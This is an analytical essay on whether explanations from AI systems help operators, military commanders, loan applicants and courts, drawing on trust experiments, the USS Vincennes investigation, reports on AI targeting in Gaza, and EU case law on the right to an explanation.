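There is some experimental evidence that predictability is valuable in itself. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, had 30 people defend cities from falling missiles in a game. A software agent aimed the gun, but players could take over aiming at any time, and only they could fire.

The researchers built two fairly accurate agents, which hit about 70% of the missiles when they played alone, and two poor ones, which hit about 30%. Within each pair, one agent's aim was always off in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other's errors were random.

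| | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the player spent aiming (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 64% | 25 |
| Accurate agent, consistent errors | 82% | 5 |
| Accurate agent, random errors | 72% | 11 |
| Poor agent, consistent errors | 60% | 24 |
| Poor agent, random errors | 58% | 28 |

With the accurate agents, the share of missiles players destroyed was ten percentage points higher when the errors were consistent, and players reported less mental effort. They also did better with the agent than they or the agent did alone, which is rare when people work with AI. None of the agents explained anything, so this supports Wood. But consistency helped little when the agents were less accurate, and players did slightly worse with those agents than with no agent.

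The agents' habits were also very easy to learn in this game, because players could see each error on the screen and the same correction always worked. An operator would take much longer to learn that a detector tends to mislabel farm trucks at dusk. Daronnat and colleagues did not test explanations, so players might have adapted even faster if someone had told them that their agent aimed too high and to the right.

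### Three warnings about explainable systems

Wood worries that armed forces will be less willing to build up this kind of familiarity if systems explain themselves, because soldiers trained on one system may then seem able to switch to another. But an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind a decision, and these may differ between the two systems.

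Wood doubts that newcomers can operate an explainable system just by reading its explanations carefully, because they don't know which explanations should make them suspicious. Jabbour's experiment supports him, since explanations that exposed a biased model did little to protect the doctors who read them.

Finally, he warns that explainability could become a "check box" for deciding whether a system may be used. An army might approve a system because it produces explanations, even though no operator can use them to predict what the system will do. Something similar has happened in business, where Bhatt found through interviews that explainability had become a formality in some organisations.

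These three warnings are about how organisations might react to explanations, and an army could guard against them by requiring training on each system, whether or not it provides explanations. Wood would probably agree, since he says he is not arguing against explainable AI. Familiarity carries some of the same risks. For example, a soldier who knows one version of a system well may assume that the next version behaves the same way.

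### What went wrong on the USS Vincennes

In Wood's view, poor teamwork led the USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, and explanations from the ship's Aegis combat system would not have helped. He also quotes another scholar who blames "overconfidence in the abilities of the system" and a poor interface.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports much of this, but not the overconfidence. Aegis worked as designed, and its data were accurate. They showed the airliner climbing throughout its flight and reaching almost 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. But in the last half-minute or so, the captain heard that the plane was descending towards him.

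These reports came mainly from a crew member whose own display would have shown the plane climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed them on without looking at the display in front of him. In this respect the crew trusted the ship's system too little. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information.

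The adviser said he had worked with the people making the reports and knew them to be reliable, so he "had no reason to doubt them". This is a problem for Wood's view that familiarity and mutual trust provide far more than explanations can. Wood means trust between a person and a machine, but on the Vincennes, trust between colleagues was the reason nobody checked the machine.

Past experience misled the captain as well. The airliners he had seen in the Gulf kept to the centre line of their air corridor, and this plane was more than three miles off it. He took that as evidence that it was not an airliner, although the corridor was 20 miles wide and the plane was well inside it.

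The crew's identification of the plane as an F-14 fighter comes closer to a failure of explanation. An operator used a device that requests an identification code from aircraft in a selected area. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The selected area stayed behind as the plane flew away, because the operator had to move it by hand. The device then displayed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably because a military aircraft on the ground had replied. Wood says a lack of understanding of the processes built into Aegis did not cause the disaster, which is fair for the altitude reports but less convincing here. A message such as "this reply came from the airport" would have explained the reading and exposed the mistake.

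It is unclear how much either mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that the crew would have treated the plane as hostile even without the F-14 label and that the altitude reports probably weren't decisive. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat, while also fighting a gun battle with small boats.

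The large screens that the captain used did not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended finding a way for them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the investigation would lead to changes in the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The officials wanted the crew to see the facts about the plane more easily, which fits Wood's view that explaining the system's reasoning was not the main problem.

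### How much a clean record can prove

If operators are to rely on knowing when a system fails, somebody has to find out. Suppose the vehicle detector from the drone example labels 300 vehicles in a test and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we can set that chance to 5%:

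$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong labels in every 10,000 vehicles.

Even this bound depends on how the test was done.

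| What happened in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 300 independent trials in realistic conditions, no failures | 1.0% |
| The same, with one failure | 1.6% |
| Ten flights with 30 vehicles each, where the detector gets all the vehicles on a flight right or all of them wrong | 26% |
| 300 independent trials with no failures, but none in snow, which makes up 5% of real use | 5.9% |

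In the flights example, the 300 vehicles amount to only ten independent trials. In the snow example, the test provides no information about the snowy cases, so the detector could be wrong in all of them.

The same calculation shows why it takes so long to become familiar with a system. If a system fails in 1% of cases, a handler has to use it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and probably many more times to recognise a pattern. The handler also has to find out about each failure. Someone whose dog runs off knows immediately, but a drone operator may never learn whether a distant truck was really military.

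An update can make a system more accurate and still let more errors through, because the operator's knowledge of where it fails is out of date. Suppose a detector gets 40 labels in 1,000 wrong, 30 of them in snow. Its operator has learned to check every label in snow and catches those 30 errors, so ten get through. An update then reduces the errors to 25, all in clear weather and most of them at dusk. If the operator keeps checking only in snow, all 25 get through, more than twice as many as before. A note with the update saying that the detector was now good in snow but worse at dusk would prevent most of these errors, provided the developer had tested it at dusk.

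A clean record is most misleading when the test data share a false cue with the training data. In the story of the tanks, the network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather. If the test photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, it could have labelled all 300 correctly, and 3,000 more from those days would not have exposed the problem. Its first failure might have been a friendly tank under a cloudy sky. Someone who learned that the network was using the clouds could have predicted this failure before it happened. Knowing why a system acts lets people work out what it will do in untested conditions, where its track record is no help.

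In reply, Wood assumes that responsible developers will look hard for such problems, and he thinks explanations are valuable at that stage. Engineers could then find out why the system fails and tell operators when it will. This seems sensible for known faults, and Rieger's experiments suggest that such warnings work. But relying on warnings works less well in situations the engineers didn't foresee. An operator who has heard only "don't use this in cloudy weather" might trust the detector when smoke covers the sky, while one who knows that it relies on the sky probably wouldn't.

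This advantage exists only if somebody has found the true reason, and Adebayo's experiments showed that engineers can easily miss a cue they don't already suspect. The operator doesn't need an explanation for every label and needs to hear about the clouds only once, preferably in training.

### What factory workers and air traffic controllers want

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, asked who would want explanations from software that would recommend machine settings at REHAU, a German plastics company. The machines include extruders, which melt plastic and press it into shape. In the plant that makes edge bands, operators control the pressure with eight settings.

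The interviewees expected operators and process engineers to want very different explanations. Operators would want two or three sentences, only when they asked, about the few rules that applied to the current situation, with no graphs or formulas. Some wouldn't want explanations at all as long as the recommendations were right. Process engineers, who look for the causes of faults and try to improve production, would want to study the whole model in depth. The director in charge of factory automation expected operators to ask for fewer explanations and engineers to ask for more as the software took over more of the work.

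This fits Wood's view that explanations mainly benefit engineers, except that interviewees thought new operators would also be grateful for them, because explanations would help them fix problems without calling a colleague. They thought very experienced operators would probably ignore the software. So explanations may be most useful to people who don't yet know the system well. One interviewee also said that operators would want to know which production lines and products the training data came from. This would help them judge when to rely on the software, though it wouldn't explain why it made a particular recommendation.

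This is thin evidence, from one pilot interview and four main ones. None of the main interviewees was a current operator, although two had started out as operators. They were also predicting what people would want from software that didn't exist yet.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) showed 11 expert controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students a program that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. One version displayed only the suggested routes. The other added a heatmap of alternative routes the program had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

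In interviews, the experts preferred the plain version. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information. Participants saw it as more useful for training and planning than for live work. These views again support Wood, but the measurements did not match them. Brain recordings indicated that both experts and students had a lower mental workload with the heatmap, and in questionnaires people were somewhat more willing to use that version. The researchers did not measure how quickly or how well anyone resolved the conflicts, so the experts may still have been right about live work.

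### Experiments on operators' performance

In Dutta, Josan and colleagues' *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), thirty people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent's help, in one session with explanations and in another without. They performed better, felt more confident, and had a better sense of the situation with explanations. This counts against Wood's claim that explanations matter little to the people using a system.

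There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Each person worked both with and without explanations, so practice could have distorted the comparison. Diagnosing an anomaly is also a kind of troubleshooting, which is where Wood expects explanations to help. One finding supports his worry about false reassurance. The researchers gave different groups agents of high, medium or low accuracy, and accuracy had no significant effect on how much people trusted the agents. But with only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

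Explanations may also help people decide when to overrule a system. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues in which people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and made more correct rejections when their trust came from transparency, which often means that a system gives reasons for its decisions. If this holds up, it is a problem for Wood's argument, because a good handler has to know when to overrule the system as well as when to rely on it.

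Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (August 2026). Fifty-seven people reviewed, after the fact, 20 alerts from software that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could ask a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

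| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, which again counts against Wood. But they also made people much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, especially with the chatbot. The chatbot group did hardly any better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They were slightly less accurate than the dashboard group, yet rated their explanations slightly more useful. This is the false reassurance that Wood warns about, and a chatbot may make it worse by presenting uncertain evidence as a coherent account.

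If each decision was simply to accept or reject the software's verdict, the averages imply that people who saw only the verdict accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted about 13 right verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones, and people with the chatbot accepted about 13 and 4.8. The explanations therefore helped only by getting people to accept more right verdicts. The figures for keeping a right answer are less certain than they look, because they come from at most six alerts per person.

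The participants knew something about AI or machine learning, but they weren't working drone operators, and they reviewed past incidents rather than flying drones. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen the alerts so that the software's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. This stopped people from using confidence as a shortcut, but it also removed one of the main clues a real operator could use to learn when the software fails. To test Wood's position directly, researchers would need to add a group that had worked with the software for weeks and learned how it tends to behave, but never saw an explanation.

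## What do explanations give a commander?

A commander has to authorise force based on outputs such as alerts and is accountable for the result, often without using the system directly. The volunteers in Nguyen's experiment only had to say whether an alert was right.

Suppose the drone's detector marks a truck and an officer asks the commander to approve a strike. An explanation of that output, such as a heatmap or a list of sources, can help the commander decide whether to approve the strike. It is almost no help with the decision someone in command made months earlier to let the unit use the detector, which depends on how often the detector is wrong and where. If the truck turns out to have been civilian, the commander will have to account for the strike. The explanation can then show what information the commander had, but not why the commander thought it was enough.

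### Approving one strike

Even for this strike, the commander needs to know more than the reasons behind the label. The law of war also forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the expected military advantage, and the features that made the truck look military don't show who is standing beside it. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can correctly identify enemy soldiers whom the law allows a commander to attack, yet miss facts that bear on whether to attack them. Philosophers discuss the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing, say, and threatens nobody at that moment. A faithful explanation of how the system recognised him as a soldier could still omit that he poses no immediate threat, which is what matters most to the commander.

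The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that armed forces often hold back, sometimes because they can't attack everything. In his example, a traditional process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 a year. Each target could come with a sound explanation, and the total destruction could still far exceed what the old process allowed. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on such systems, such as presuming a strike unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without the software would show more restraint in a war between bitter enemies.

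*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) addresses the options a commander never sees because the software filters them out before anyone weighs them. This problem is different from overreliance, because a commander could carefully examine every building on the screen and still never learn about a better target, or a reason to wait, that the software had left out.

### An experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel

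Lawyers and ethicists often assume that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026). They built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the design as a survey in which participants judge target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

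Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This is algorithm aversion, the opposite of what the lawyers and ethicists had feared. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of overreliance, but he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. He gives no approval rates, so it is unclear how large the difference was.

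The researchers call the added material "explainable AI" features. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, the second experiment showed participants three points of source data with each proposed strike. If so, they learned what intelligence supported the recommendation, but not how the system had weighed it. According to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026), Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel argue that even decision makers with access to the raw intelligence can't reconstruct why a system chose a target, because the choice may rest on correlations among millions of variables.

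The sources may be the more useful of the two for approving a strike, because an officer can check a photograph or an intercepted call. But a person or program has to choose which three points to show, and if those are the three that best support the strike, the officer sees only one side of the case. An old photograph of a military compound would have supported the strike on the school in Minab.

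It is also unclear whether the added information improved anyone's judgement. The abstract says it promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but the result Shereshevsky emphasises is about approval, and people can approve more strikes for good or bad reasons. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistakes.

| | Strikes approved | Sound | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
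| Without details | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| With details, if officers judge better | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| With details, if officers are merely more willing | 70 | 58 | 12 |

Counting only approvals would give the same result for the last two rows, although one has three times as many mistaken strikes as the other. The experiments with doctors and drone alerts give some reason to worry about the last row, since explanations in those experiments often made people accept more advice without helping them reject the wrong advice. The blog reader also lists personal traits associated with more approvals, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics, neither of which has anything to do with the quality of the intelligence.

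### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Accounts from the war in Gaza suggest little aversion to AI recommendations. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises what six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call about Lavender. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and feeling like no more than "a stamp of approval". The sources said that Lavender had identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an internal assessment found roughly one identification in ten to be wrong. Nobody has independently audited that error rate, but applied to 37,000 people it would mean about 3,700 mistaken identifications.

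A person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, so a longer explanation would have been useless without more time. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 11 weeks. Whoever set the pace of the campaign therefore determined how useful an explanation could be.

The Israeli military disputes this picture. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it does not by itself make anyone a lawful target. Its position in The Jerusalem Post is close to the article's headline, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say that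 Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

The experiment and the press reports could both be right, because they describe different things. The experiment compared how readily officers approved strikes based on the system's information and on a human officer's. Officers who approved 95 of 100 strikes on a colleague's word and 90 of 100 on the system's would show algorithm aversion while still approving almost everything. Survey participants also don't face a queue of thousands of names or a superior waiting for the next one, and they may be more careful because researchers are watching.

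The survey's participants were most reluctant to trust the system when expected civilian harm was high, but in a real war, commanders' rules may already set how much harm is acceptable. According to the NZ Herald, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The military says its assessments follow the law. If the testimony is accurate, a reviewer could have followed the rules and still approved strikes that many of the participants would have hesitated over.

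Familiarity may also turn aversion into overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more overreliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The survey's participants were seeing the replica for the first time, whereas an officer who has checked hundreds of names and found most of them plausible may stop checking carefully. The press accounts, meanwhile, come from a handful of anonymous officers who chose to speak, and their experience may not have been typical.

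### West Point cadets and a sentence about testing

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Nobody got an explanation of the advice, but participants read either that its source had been extensively tested in these conditions or that it was still being tested.

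| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Chance of doing so when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

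Cadets followed the AI into error less than half as often as civilians did. Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That row probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, we would expect about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

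The last two rows are more relevant to command. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for an untested one, and it made little difference to them whether the source was an AI or a person. The civilians hardly distinguished between the tested and untested sources. So the future officers used information about testing, at least in a simple task. But the experiment can't show that this improved their decisions, because the "well-tested" source was no more accurate than the other one.

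It is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from military training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, about what they would have scored by guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but cadets may differ from civilians in other ways. The results also may not apply to commanders deciding on a strike, since the cadets were looking at a wing on a screen.

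### What senior officers say they would trust

Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges are closer to real command. In October 2023, the researcher Paul Lushenko gave them a conjoint survey, which randomly varies the features of hypothetical systems to estimate how much each feature matters. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, reports that each officer rated nine scenarios drawn from thousands of possible combinations, and that officers questioned the merits of teaming up with machines.

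In the full study, *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) finds that officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control. International oversight also increased their trust. The officers weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

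These are facts about what a system is for, how well it works and who oversees it, and a commander can know all of them without an explanation of any individual output. But the survey measured stated trust in imaginary systems. Lushenko also warns that military culture can affect trust, because subordinates may adopt a system when they see their leaders favour it. An officer who answers cautiously in a classroom might therefore behave differently under a general who favours the system.

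### Deciding whether to field a system

Someone deciding whether to field a system needs to know how it will perform over thousands of uses, and individual explanations are a poor way to find out. Test results with clear limits on use are probably the best alternative. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) defines the trust that armed forces should aim for as "assured reliance", built on clear claims, evidence and accountability. For the vehicle detector, a claim might be that it wrongly marks no more than 2% of civilian trucks on open roads in daylight, and the evidence would be a test in those conditions.

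Limits on where the detector is used matter even when it works equally well everywhere. Suppose it marks 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian trucks as military. On a road beside an army base, 200 of every 1,000 trucks are military, while on a road through a market town only 10 of every 1,000 are.

| Per 1,000 trucks | Road by the base | Road through the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks marked | 180 | 9 |
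| Civilian trucks marked | 16 | 20 |
| **Share of marks that are wrong** | **8%** | **69%** |

The heatmaps could look the same on both roads, with the brightest patch over the cargo bed. A commander who had seen the detector do well near the base and found its explanations sensible would have no warning that most of its marks in the town were wrong. A one-sentence instruction to use the detector only near the base would prevent most of these mistakes.

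In practice, the detector would probably also get worse in a new place. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice. This supports strict limits on use, and it is also a problem for anyone who relies on test results, because an enemy can change its vehicles or tactics after the test.

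A low error rate can mislead a commander as well if the system multiplies the number of targets. The Open University researchers imagine software that makes 90% fewer errors per target but leads to 300 times as many targets and attacks. The number of mistaken identifications would then be

$$0.1 \times 300 = 30$$

times as high as before. Whether this is worth it depends on the military value of the extra targets, but someone in command has to make that judgement for the whole campaign, and explaining each target separately would not bring it up. Arab48 reports their view that AI changed the pace and scale of Israel's target production more than its accuracy.

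Test results are less useful for advice that has no track record. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that the more creative AI becomes at devising strategies, the harder its plans will be to understand. No one can test a plan for a unique campaign hundreds of times, but an explanation of the plan's assumptions could be valuable, even if it doesn't describe how the model works. If the plan depends on the enemy running out of fuel in three days, the staff can look for evidence about the enemy's supply. They can also run the plan in a war game, though the game may include the same mistaken assumptions.

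### What official bodies ask for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that technical indicators can't replace human legal judgement and that commanders remain responsible for decisions they make with AI support. It also wants users to consider uncertainties, assumptions and biases in the system, in themselves and in how the two interact. An explanation of one output could reveal some of the system's uncertainties, but it is unlikely to reveal that the commander is tired or expects an attack.

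In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is more specific about what people should know. Under the declaration, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train people who use or approve such systems to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". A commander could meet that standard with good test results, training and clear limits, without being able to explain a particular output.

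*Through a Glass, Darkly* says that commitments to have commanders understand AI systems are already under strain in Ukraine and Gaza, partly because of the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and the lack of clear guidelines on how much commanders need to understand. For example, a unit that buys a commercial drone module may know little about its training data, so even a commander who asks the right questions may get no answers.

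International rules are at an early stage. In a 2025 draft, the United Nations group on autonomous weapons asked states to detect, correct or mitigate people's bias towards trusting automation. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for such weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Because the rules are for autonomous weapons, they may not cover systems such as Maven or Lavender, where a person formally approves each target.

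### The account given afterwards

After a mistaken strike, a stored explanation can show what the commander saw when approving it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department's Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, distinguishes this kind of traceability from accountability. It defines traceability as the ability to use a system's logs and data to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability requires a person who must answer for what they did or failed to do, so an army could have perfect logs and still hold nobody responsible.

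Explanations can even make it easier to avoid responsibility. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Whether or not that describes Gaza fairly, if software attaches a reason to every target, a commander can cite the reason without having considered whether it was a good one, and the recorded explanation would then look like a record of human judgement.

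But an explanation can also make it harder for a commander to excuse a mistake. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A mistaken strike is not necessarily a crime, but what the commander knew matters to anyone judging the decision. If the screen showed that nobody had confirmed a building's military use for ten years, the commander could hardly claim to have had no reason for doubt. A commander who had seen only the word "military" might have a better excuse, unless commanders were expected to ask how old the information was.

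The Israeli military's formal position is that a person always makes the final decision, and according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, AI tools have not changed the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. This makes it clear who approved a strike, but that person may not have made the decision that mattered most. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher up in the organisation. The same is true if a senior commander allows 20 seconds for a review or fields a detector in a town where most of its marks are wrong. The system's explanations would not include those decisions, so the armed forces would have to record separately who made them and on what evidence.

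## Do explanations serve the people affected by a decision and those who investigate it?

A court judging a mistaken military strike depends on the armed forces for evidence, much as a rejected loan applicant depends on the bank. The applicant wants to contest a decision, the court has to judge one, and an accident investigator has to reconstruct one. None of them runs the AI system, and the organisation that does may have something to lose by explaining the decision fully.

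### A refusal and five ways to explain it

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been €4,000 higher. An invented rule shows what this counterfactual does and doesn't tell her. Income and debts are in thousands of euros:

score = income − debts + 2 × years in current job − 6 (in certain districts only)

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 38. According to its file, the applicant earns €40,000 a year, owes €8,000, has been in her job for four years and lives in one of those districts. She scores 40 − 8 + 8 − 6 = 34.

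The explanation is true, and she can use it. She knows how narrowly she missed, and can look for better-paid work or try another bank. But the bank could have given her any of these explanations instead.

| What could have been different | Score | What she could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Income €4,000 higher | 38 | Look for better-paid work |
| Debts €4,000 lower | 38 | Repay part of what she owes |
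| Two more years in the job | 38 | Wait |
| A home in another district | 40 | Challenge the rule |
| No record of a €5,000 debt that she has already repaid | 39 | Have the file corrected |

The explanation about income implies that she needs to earn more. She might spend a year looking for a better job when a letter about the repaid debt would have been enough. The software can't detect the error because nothing in its data shows that she repaid the money. A copy of the figures the bank used would help her find the error more than a counterfactual would, because she knows what she owes.

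A counterfactual can also be valuable as evidence when the person affected can't act on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the bank would have approved them if they were 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but could use the explanation to argue in court that the bank discriminates by age. If the bank left out everything applicants can't change, in order to give practical advice, it would also leave out much of the evidence of discrimination.

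Some problems don't appear in any explanation of a single decision. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom hiring software rejects. An explanation might list the features of her CV that counted against her but leave out whose careers the software learned from, how it learned, and why its designers described applicants by those features. If nearly all the people in the training data had unbroken careers, the software might mark Nora down for a gap in hers. "Rejected because of a career gap" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her that the software had hardly any evidence about people like her.

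### Why the advice can expire

Suppose the loan applicant takes the bank's advice and returns a year later with an income of €44,000. The extra year in her job adds two points, so she now scores 40. But the bank has raised its cut-off to 42, so it refuses her again.

Retraining a model can have the same effect even if nobody decides to be stricter. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model on the same German credit data. For a typical person on whom both models agreed, they generated counterfactuals that would reverse the first model's decision. Fewer than half of these counterfactuals also reversed the second model's decision. This figure may overstate the usual risk, because a routine update would probably change less than a switch to another kind of model.

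The bank could solve the problem by honouring its advice for a fixed period, such as a year, though it would then have to make a few loans that its new model would refuse. Otherwise, it should at least tell applicants that the advice describes the current model and may not apply when they come back.

### What European law lets her obtain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may use them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

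The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Selbst and Powles called this the wrong question, because the regulation's binding rights together required an explanation in practice.

The EU's Court of Justice has since come close to that view. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't easily avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

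The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, although the company had told her nothing further. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still considering what the company had to tell her.

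The Court found that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

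A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this.

The loan applicant should therefore be able to find out which of her data the bank used and how they affected the decision. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, where she could spot the repaid debt, and to have mistakes corrected. She probably can't demand the exact formula or the source code.

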